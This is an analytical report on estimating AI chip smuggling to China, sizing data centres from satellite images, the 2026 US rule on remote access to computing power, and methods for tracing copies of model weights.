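| 10% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.10 | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 | 902,400 |
| 80% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.80 | 282,000 |

At 80%, the two adjustments cancel out, so the total matches the list. At 10%, the total would be roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

Nobody knows the right value for any of these inputs, so the model uses a Monte Carlo simulation. The researcher gives each input a range and decides which values in it are more likely. A computer then picks a random value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 estimate by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, used 200,000 repetitions.

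One repetition of the diversion model might assume that 60% of the Super Micro servers and 30% of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. Adding the smaller cases gives about 148,000 H100e. If the same repetition assumes 75% accuracy and 20% detection, the total is about 555,000 (148,000 × 0.75 ÷ 0.20). After all the repetitions, the researcher reports the median total and the range that contains the middle 90% of totals. These figures show what the assumptions imply, but if the true detection rate is 5%, the researcher can't discover that by running more repetitions.

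The diversion side of the model gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is below the list's alleged total of 282,000, so that total can't be treated as a minimum.

The median is also well below the 902,400 in the table, mainly because the model discounts the two biggest cases separately. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of each range reduces Super Micro from about 141,000 H100e to 106,000 and Megaspeed from 111,000 to 56,000. The total for all listed cases then falls to about 191,000, and the formula gives 612,000 at a detection rate of 25%.

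An inconsistency in the published detection rate may explain the rest. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 10–80% with a median of 25% in its main text, but 10–60% with a median of 24.5% in a note. Models like this often use a lognormal distribution, in which a value is as likely to be below half the median as above double it. The median is then the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5% for 10–60% and 28% for 10–80%. The stated median therefore fits the note's range. But the formula gives about 540,000 at 28%, close to the published total, which fits the main text's range instead. The model may have changed between drafts. The choice of range matters most for the low end of the estimate, where the simple formula gives 376,000 H100e at a detection rate of 60% and 282,000 at 80%.

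### Starting from the sellers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists can find these vendors because the vendors advertise and selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and had contact with 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

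In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) used this reporting to estimate that there were 38 to 150 vendors. They reasoned that the true number could plausibly be half what reporters had found, because some stores may have no real stock, or double, because some of the largest sellers may not advertise. Epoch AI uses the same range for 2024 and a wider one, 20 to 200, for 2025, when fewer articles counted vendors.

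For sales per vendor, Epoch AI again follows the CNAS paper, with a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper bound to an annual rate of 40,000 for April to July 2025, when Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China. The Financial Times reported that one vendor, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips during that period.

Finally, the model scales up its estimate to include chips that users import themselves instead of buying on the grey market, the trade outside Nvidia's authorised channels. It assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through grey-market sellers, with a range of 57% to 96%.

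A rough estimate for 2024 uses the middle of each range on a lognormal curve. About 75 vendors selling 1,565 chips each gives a total of 118,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 raises that to 144,000. The full model allows for a few very large sellers, which raise the total. Its median estimate for both years is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Sales per vendor is the weakest number on this side. Grunewald and Fist calculated from news reports that the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, which is almost at the bottom of the model's range. If all 75 vendors sold that many, the 2024 total would be only about 18,000 chips, even after scaling up. They chose a much higher range because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and typical monthly orders in the hundreds. These reports are a fair reason to expect some very large sellers,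 but Grunewald and Fist also point out that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, so the typical vendor may be smaller than the coverage suggests. Most of the estimated trade therefore comes from big sellers who appear only a few times in the reporting.

### Combining the two results

Epoch AI combines the two estimates and gives more weight to diversion, because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000, despite the weights, because the model averages the two estimates in each run. Both have a long tail of very high totals, and averaging spreads their effect over more of the results, which raises the median.

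Averaging also narrows the range, since a very high draw on one side is usually paired with a more ordinary one on the other. This narrowing is reasonable only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated, but five cases appear on both the diversion and resale lists. The Financial Times report of more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in mid-2025 may also describe some of the same servers as the Super Micro indictment.

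An alternative is to pick one of the two models at random in each repetition. The median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000, and the low end of the range between 180,000 and 230,000. The published low end of 290,000 is therefore probably too high. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but its own range implies about a one-in-twenty chance that the total is below 290,000.

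Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales. Even if the estimate of 660,000 H100e is right, it is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, though a much larger share of China's.

### Three estimates from the same evidence

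Two earlier estimates seem to support the model. For CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. ChinaTalk estimated 312,000 H100e for 2025. The table compares each with the April 2026 model's estimate for the same year, using Epoch AI's conversions between units. Figures in brackets are 90% ranges.

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | April 2026 model, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | April 2026 model, H100e |
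|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

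The April 2026 total is 23% higher than the earlier one in chips but 47% higher in H100e. Most of the difference between these percentages comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers moved. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% were H100s or H200s. In the CNAS model, that share was about 67%, and more of the chips were older, weaker A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were Blackwell chips, and a B200, one of the main Blackwell models, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

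The bottom row of the earlier H100e column is larger than the sum of the two rows above it because it is ChinaTalk's own total. ChinaTalk assumed that nearly all the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and counted the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. Epoch AI converts practically the same chips to 103,000 H100e.

The three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and sales volumes from CNAS. All three also depend on the same few newspaper investigations, so a mistake in those articles would bias all three estimates in the same direction.

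New reporting can also change estimates substantially. In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald thought there was a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was eleven times as high. News of the Super Micro charges alone led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms themselves and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards with export-controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying these averages to all the listings gives a total of roughly 100,000 chips. This fits their median estimate, but they call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Only one platform showed sellers' stock, and only sometimes. Some listings were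 probably fake, and two brokers may also have advertised the same servers.

ChinaTalk could also check its supply-side estimate of China's total computing power against a colleague's independent estimate, which was based on what China's AI companies would need to train and run their models. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement supports the total but provides little evidence about smuggling, which makes up only about a sixth of it. If smugglers had moved nothing, the supply-side total would have been about 2.3 million, and if they had moved twice as much, about 3.3 million. Both are well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

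Later studies can also rely on the estimate without this being obvious. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, it added smuggled chips to its data on who owns the world's AI chips the day after it published the model. Anyone who now uses those data to check the smuggling estimate would be checking it partly against itself.

### A detection rate borrowed from tax evasion

The detection rate matters more than any other input on the diversion side, and none of the evidence for it comes from chip smuggling. Epoch AI says that detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud influenced its estimate. It considers these crimes closer to chip smuggling than drug smuggling is, because they also involve financial deception. It also argues that detection is easier than interception. Investigators who catch a server dealer can go through years of invoices, while police who seize one drug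 shipment may learn nothing about earlier ones.

The comparison with tax overstates investigators' ability to detect smuggled chips. A tax authority receives a return from almost everyone and can audit a random sample to find out how much its ordinary checks miss. There is no public equivalent for AI servers. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia in 2025, and Chinese law and a US–China agreement limited what it could investigate inside China. Together, these differences and limits suggest a detection rate below 25%.

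Other differences point to a higher detection rate. One company makes most of the smuggled chips, and it can identify servers by serial number. Large schemes also attract attention because they involve thousands of servers and hundreds of millions of dollars. If larger schemes are more likely to be detected, the share of chips detected will be higher than the share of schemes detected. The model uses the share of chips, whereas fraud detection rates often describe the share of offenders. A rate of 25% implies that unseen schemes moved three times as many chips as the known ones. Since Super Micro and Megaspeed dominate the list, that would require either several more schemes of their size or very many small ones.

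The rate also changes over time. Chips smuggled in early 2024 have had much longer to turn up in an investigation than chips smuggled in late 2025. Applying a single rate to both years will probably underestimate the more recent smuggling.

Small changes to the list have large effects on the total. With 80% accuracy and 25% detection, each H100e on the list adds 3.2 H100e to the estimate. If none of the missing chips from one company, Megaspeed, went to China, the simple formula's result falls by about 355,000 H100e, from about 902,000 to 547,000.

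*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by The Information that contains a much larger allegation. According to two people who know the Megaspeed executive Alice Huang, she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more chips than on the whole April list. Some of them may be Megaspeed's missing chips, and some may have arrived after 2025.

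If all 240,000 were new to the list, dated from 2024–25 and counted as one H100e each, the simple formula's estimate would rise from about 902,000 to 1.67 million. But the discovery might instead mean that detection is better than 25%, because journalists have now found a large part of what was hidden. If the true total were 902,000, the detection rate would have risen to about 46%. The formula cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, so each new scandal could mean that there is more smuggling than researchers thought or that less of it is still hidden.

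### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish and find marks on 20. A quarter of the second catch was marked, so the first catch was probably about a quarter of the lake, which therefore holds about 400 fish. This method is called capture–recapture, and the formula is:

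total = size of first list × size of second list ÷ number on both lists

Applied to smuggling, this method would replace the borrowed detection rate with a measured one. If two groups of investigators independently compiled lists of schemes, the share of the second group's list that also appeared on the first group's would estimate the first group's detection rate.

Epoch AI does not use the method, which would fail on the data in its tables. The diversion table has 12 alleged cases. The resale table describes six individual sellers, five of whom are also in the diversion table. The formula gives 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 cases in total, and an implied detection rate of 83%. That can't be right, because reporters had found dozens of vendors by the summer of 2024. The method needs two independent samples, but these tables overlap heavily because the same articles described both how a seller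 diverted the chips and how he sold them in China.

Lists can also be related in less obvious ways, because prosecutors read newspapers, journalists follow court cases, and very large schemes are likely to end up on both lists. These links make the overlap too big and the estimated total too small. The total can instead be too large if journalists deliberately look for cases that prosecutors have missed. The estimate also leaves out any scheme so well hidden that it could never appear on either list.

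A list from a different kind of source would help. C4ADS (2026), for example, used trade data and Chinese government records instead of press articles. But to compare its list with another, researchers would need to recognise the same chips on both, and court papers and shipping records can leave out the real buyer's name. Serial numbers would work much better because they identify each chip, as a mark identifies a fish. One list could cover servers offered for sale in China, and the other could cover servers that inspectors could not find in South-East Asia.

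### Data that would narrow the range

The easiest way to improve the estimate would be to get better information about the two biggest cases. Grunewald notes that Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, so Nvidia could presumably publish the number. Liaw's trial may also show how many of the Super Micro servers went to China. Counting all of them rather than half adds about 70,000 H100e to the list and, at the model's central rates, about 226,000 to the total.

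To estimate resales, journalists or researchers could ask a random sample of vendors about their stock and monthly sales. Vendors may exaggerate, but even a rough survey would be better evidence than an average of the orders that happened to make the news. The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records is a partial cross-check, but it covers only one route and is compatible with almost any total in the published range.

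A random check of exported servers would help most, because it would measure diversion directly. If inspectors picked 1,000 servers at random from those shipped to South-East Asia and could not find 80, then between about 6% and 10% of all the servers shipped there would be missing. Not every missing server would be in China, but the uncertainty would be far smaller than the eightfold range in the detection rate.

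Grunewald and Fist propose two measures that would make such checks easier. Chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Owners would also have to notify BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips moved or changed owners within three months, and give the serial numbers and the new owner's name and address. Smugglers could file false notices, but if one of the reported chips later turned up in Shanghai, investigators would know who had filed the notice and could check every other chip that person had reported.

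## What can be seen of data centres and of rented computing power?

Smugglers can disguise the route a server takes, but the server still needs electricity when it arrives. Ten thousand servers with eight H100s each need about 100 megawatts, as much as 80,000 or so American homes. They give off the same amount of heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Analysts can therefore estimate from satellite images how many AI chips a large data centre holds, though finding out who is using the chips is much harder.

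### How analysts find and size a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute's researchers find and measure the sites in its public directory of AI data centres. They usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

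From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. The researchers look for a combination of three features:

- Cooling units: rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators: a row of boxes beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In China it is often inside a building, but cables still come out of it.

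Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent but blurry. They show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Permits give some details that images don't show. American data centres normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application often gives the number of generators, the power of each, the owner and the planned number of buildings. Developers usually install enough generators to run the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centres. Companies also publish some figures voluntarily. For example, the developer Crusoe published the power capacity and number of chips for the site it is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas.

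If there are no such figures, the researchers estimate power from the cooling:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The researchers estimate the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. They have compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

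At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. The method failed badly at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

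Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so for an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true value would usually be between about 70 and 140. Its researchers tuned the cooling model on some of the same sites they use to measure its errors, so the errors at new sites may be larger.

### From power to chips

The next step is a division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × overhead)

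The overhead covers everything else in the computer halls that uses electricity, such as ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Epoch AI uses an overhead factor of 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 servers, which hold 72 Blackwell chips each.

Abilene is a good example because Epoch AI has six sources for its power. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147, including cooling and other building services. It assumes that a site's total peak power is 1.2 times its IT power if one of the biggest cloud companies runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. Dividing 147 by 1.4 leaves 105 megawatts for the computers. Nvidia rates a Blackwell chip in these servers at up to 1,200 watts, or about 2,090 watts with the overhead. The building could therefore run about 50,000 chips. The lowest and highest power estimates would give about 48,000 and 65,000.

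Each Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 50,000 of them come to roughly 126,000 H100e. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the building held H100s would estimate about 74,000 chips, because each H100 uses less power, but those would amount to only 74,000 H100e. Misidentifying the chip can therefore distort the estimate more than misjudging the power.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power today and will have 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts in 2028. Power would rise by two thirds while computing capacity would more than quadruple, because Google's newer chips do far more computation per watt.

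### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published *Huawei Horinger*, one of the few detailed public estimates of a Chinese data centre. *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has a current capacity of 81,000 H100e, 170 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

Huawei began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. The researchers counted only the west and south zones, because the north zone lacks the cooling capacity that AI servers need. They then worked out when each building started up:

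| Building | Operational | IT power added | Capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |
| 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e |

A spinning fan is the best sign that a building is running. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade leaves coloured smears in the image. In March 2026, the researchers saw water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. The researchers dated Building 2 from a local government notice that it had passed a completion check in September, and added three months for installing the servers.

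Nobody can identify the chips in these images, so the researchers infer from Huawei's product schedule and other sources that the site uses the company's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. They estimate that Building 6 holds 76,000 chips by multiplying its reported capacity of 100,000 accelerator cards by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. The 135 megawatts would then supply about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including overhead.

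Epoch AI concluded that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e. The known errors are too small to explain the gap. The researchers apply the 76% to the existing buildings too. If every rack were in use instead, Horinger's share would be about 9%, and if its power were also 1.4 times the estimate, the share would be about 13%.

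But comparing two sites reveals little about two countries. Epoch AI's smuggling study implied that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Horinger would be about 4% of that. China's remaining chips must be in dozens of other places, many of which outsiders have never measured.

### How much the public datasets cover

At launch, Epoch AI's directory covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of that power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimated share for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

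The range is so wide partly because both figures used to calculate it are uncertain. The researchers divide the capacity they have found by the total in Epoch AI's chip sales database, which is itself an estimate. The directory also omits most sites that opened before 2024 and all planned sites where construction has not begun.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted individual computing clusters instead of buildings, and estimated that it covered 10–20% of the world total in March 2025. Its finding that China had 15% of the known total rests on a small and uneven sample.

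Both datasets probably miss a larger share of China's capacity than of America's. Most of the sites in the directory are American. Its researchers accept smaller sites abroad to balance the coverage, but they have less evidence there because many governments don't put permits online. The Federal Reserve's warning that the Chinese cluster figures are a lower bound applies to the national total, and the estimate for any one site, including Horinger, could still be too high.

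The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own, that satellite images can be used to check them, and that such images could one day help verify international agreements on AI. The study is not an independent test of the method, because it uses data from Epoch AI's directory, which its author had worked on.

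### What doesn't show from above

Small data centres are the biggest gap in monitoring. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Such sites are well suited to smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips. If the chips were all H100s, they would need about 940 megawatts. A single site of that size would be among the most conspicuous buildings in China, but if the chips were split between a hundred sites, each would need only about 9 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre can supply without new construction.

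Some large buildings are hard to measure too. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Sites that mix AI with ordinary computing are also hard to assess. At Horinger, Huawei put the two in separate zones with different cooling. But if a cloud company puts AI servers on one floor and its customers' email on another, the same rooftop fans cool both, and an analyst who attributes all the power to AI chips will overestimate how many there are.

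The researchers usually guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For a Microsoft building that started up in the second quarter of 2025, they assume Nvidia B200s. This method is reasonable for a company whose purchases are fairly well understood, but much less reliable for a Chinese operator that may have bought from smugglers, since the building would look the same whether it held Huawei or Nvidia chips.

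### Who is using the chips?

Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a data centre, even one it has measured well, because many rental contracts are secret. For example, on its page on Omaha, it lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative".

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported the best-known example of renting computing power across a border. That March, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data, trained the model there and planned to take the result home. According to the Journal, the employer had rented the servers through a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent.

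At eight chips per server, the company could use about 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, they would have needed about 3.4 megawatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. No chip entered China, so even perfect customs records would have shown nothing wrong. Software that reports a chip's location would have correctly placed them all in Malaysia. The Journal learned of the arrangement from people who knew about it.

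Rentals sometimes leave a paper trail, as Northwestern Polytechnical University's H200 contracts did, but a private company renting abroad doesn't have to publish anything.

There is no good public figure for how many chips Chinese companies use abroad. The closest is in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power, initially about 2.7 million H100e, which includes an allowance for access to Western cloud services. That allowance may not cover Malaysian or Singaporean operators. ChinaTalk also checked the total against the needs of China's AI companies, but this can't show how much of the computing power is abroad, because a model needs the same amount of computation wherever the chips are.

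The difference between ChinaTalk's figure of 2.7 million H100e and Epoch AI's 2 million may not all be rented computing power, because the two organisations also disagree about how many chips were smuggled, and perhaps about lawful sales and domestic production. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme to enforce its existing rules and to learn how companies get around them. The scheme would require cloud companies to verify who is renting.

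### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US export controls mostly did not cover renting computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia has needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but the Chinese company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian-owned data centre, which did not need a licence to buy them.

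The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. News summaries have described it in conflicting ways. The summary on Johnson's article, for instance, describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations". The rule's text, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, contains two tests, and neither matches that description.

The first test depends on the data centre's customers. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, "wherever located", that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case. Under the second test, advanced chips now need a licence if they are going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whoever the customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add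 more countries after consulting other officials. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the second test if the required reports are filed, but not from the first.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a "significant" amount at a total processing performance of 12,000,000, which is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. The table applies the two tests to invented cases, assuming that no other restriction applies and that the seller knows who the customers are.

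| Data centre | Customers | Licence for new chips? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian banks | Yes | Destination |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | American companies | No, with reporting | US exemption |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | A Chinese company using 1,000 H100s | Yes | Customer |
| Norwegian-owned, in Norway | A Chinese company using 1,000 H100s | Yes | Customer |
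| Norwegian-owned, in Norway | A Chinese company using 500 H100s | No | Below the threshold |

Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Operators that did so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

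Whether the 300 servers in the Journal's story would exceed the threshold depends on their chips. With eight H100s each, they would total about 38 million, more than three times the threshold, but with eight A100s each, the total would be about 11.98 million, just under it.

The legal position on past rentals is less clear. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centre deployments that Chinese companies used remotely, so researchers who find an old rental contract should be careful about calling it a violation.

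The rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check their customers, including whether people in China or the other listed countries own any part of them, directly or indirectly. Outsiders can repeat part of this check in company registers. They would have found a Malaysian company behind the 300 servers, and then an offshore parent whose owners might not be on any public record. They also cannot measure how much computing power a customer uses. Running 760 H100s takes only about 1 megawatt, and Epoch AI says it may be missing many sites below about 100 megawatts.

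The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese video company could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad for its recommendations without triggering the customer test. The operator would need a licence if the company used those chips to train a large language model, but the two uses look the same from outside the data centre.

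## Can model weights be followed once they are copied?

The engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia needed 60 hard drives for their training data, with about 1.3 terabytes on each drive on average. They could probably have carried the finished model home on one drive, because a model with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per weight.

They could also have sent it over a network. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, would carry it in about 13 minutes. A 1-gigabit connection, which many households can buy, would take a little over two hours. Developers often compress weights to half a byte each, which halves these times but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

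The conditions that help arms trackers are mostly missing here, though published weights differ from those that a developer keeps secret:

| Condition | Published weights | Secret weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few enough to list? | Releases yes, copies no | Only the developer knows |
| Visible to outsiders? | The release is, later copies mostly aren't | No |
| Lasting marks? | Partly, in the weights themselves | Partly, but outsiders have no original to compare |
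| Slow delivery? | No | No |
| Does the recipient want people to know? | Sometimes | A thief doesn't |
| Will the maker answer questions? | Often, but it doesn't know who has copies | Rarely |
| Can an investigator get hold of one? | Yes, anyone can download it | Only after a leak |

The last row shows the one real advantage of tracing model weights over tracing missile parts. Anyone can download an exact copy of an open-weight model for comparison, whereas investigators cannot order a new missile. Outsiders therefore have a fair chance of recognising a copy once they can examine it, but finding the copy is much harder.

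### What download counts measure

Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, an American website that hosts them without charge. Each model's page shows how many recent downloads it has had and usually its licence. Someone who uploads a modified version of another person's model can name the original as its parent, and the site then links the two. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the site hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025.

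Download counts do not measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, usually a small settings file and not the weights. A cloud server that fetches the model every time it restarts adds to the count each time, while a company that downloads it once and installs it on 5,000 machines adds one.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI designed it to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. Three million new people a month are unlikely to have had suitable hardware, so automated and repeated downloads probably make up most of the total.

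Download rankings are also hard to interpret. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times as large as others. Someone monitoring dangerous capabilities would care mainly about the large ones.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. In the last year of that period, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of downloads and American developers' for about 16%. These shares are based on the developers' countries and don't show where the models were downloaded. They may also understate Chinese influence, because many popular models come from hobbyists and small groups that adapted a big company's model.

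Researchers build family trees to see how one model influences others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and connected them using the parents that uploaders declared. They found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's terms. Such trees may therefore be missing links, since an uploader who gets the licence wrong may also leave out the parent.

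Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have trained further to remove their safeguards. Uploaders openly label many of these "uncensored", so anyone can find them by searching for that word. But someone who removes the safeguards to commit a crime has no reason to upload the result.

Hugging Face also can't count copies people get elsewhere. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, runs its own hosting site, ModelScope. People also share weights through file-sharing networks, and companies keep internal copies. Even a complete count of copies would not show how people used them.

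Most public evidence of use comes from users who choose to talk about it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. Airbnb's chief executive had already said publicly in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen. These few well-known examples show that companies use the models, but not how common the practice is.

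### Testing whether one model comes from another

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claim that it trained a model from scratch. Training starts from random numbers, which differ between developers who start separately. Further training usually changes the weights only a little, so a modified copy stays much closer to its parent than two unrelated models are to each other.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

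1. Measure the similarity between the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's internal units, which moves the numbers around without changing how the model behaves, and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
3. Compare the results. If the original pair is more similar than all of 99 shuffled pairs, there was only a 1% chance of that happening with two independently trained models.

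The researchers applied tests of this kind to all 210 possible pairs among 21 models, and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat the simple version of the test by shuffling the model's units before releasing it. The researchers therefore devised another test that first matches units by how they respond to the same text. This test still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers of a model from scratch.

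Comparing weights requires both sets, so if a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders have to work from the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to a model and to another suspected of being derived from it. They counted how often both chose the same next word and compared that rate with the rates for unrelated models. In trials with more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80–90% of the models that were derived from another.

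Those figures already reflect ordinary further training, since people had made most of the derived models that way. But the largest model tested had about 4 billion weights, while the largest open-weight models have around a trillion. The results might be better or worse at that size.

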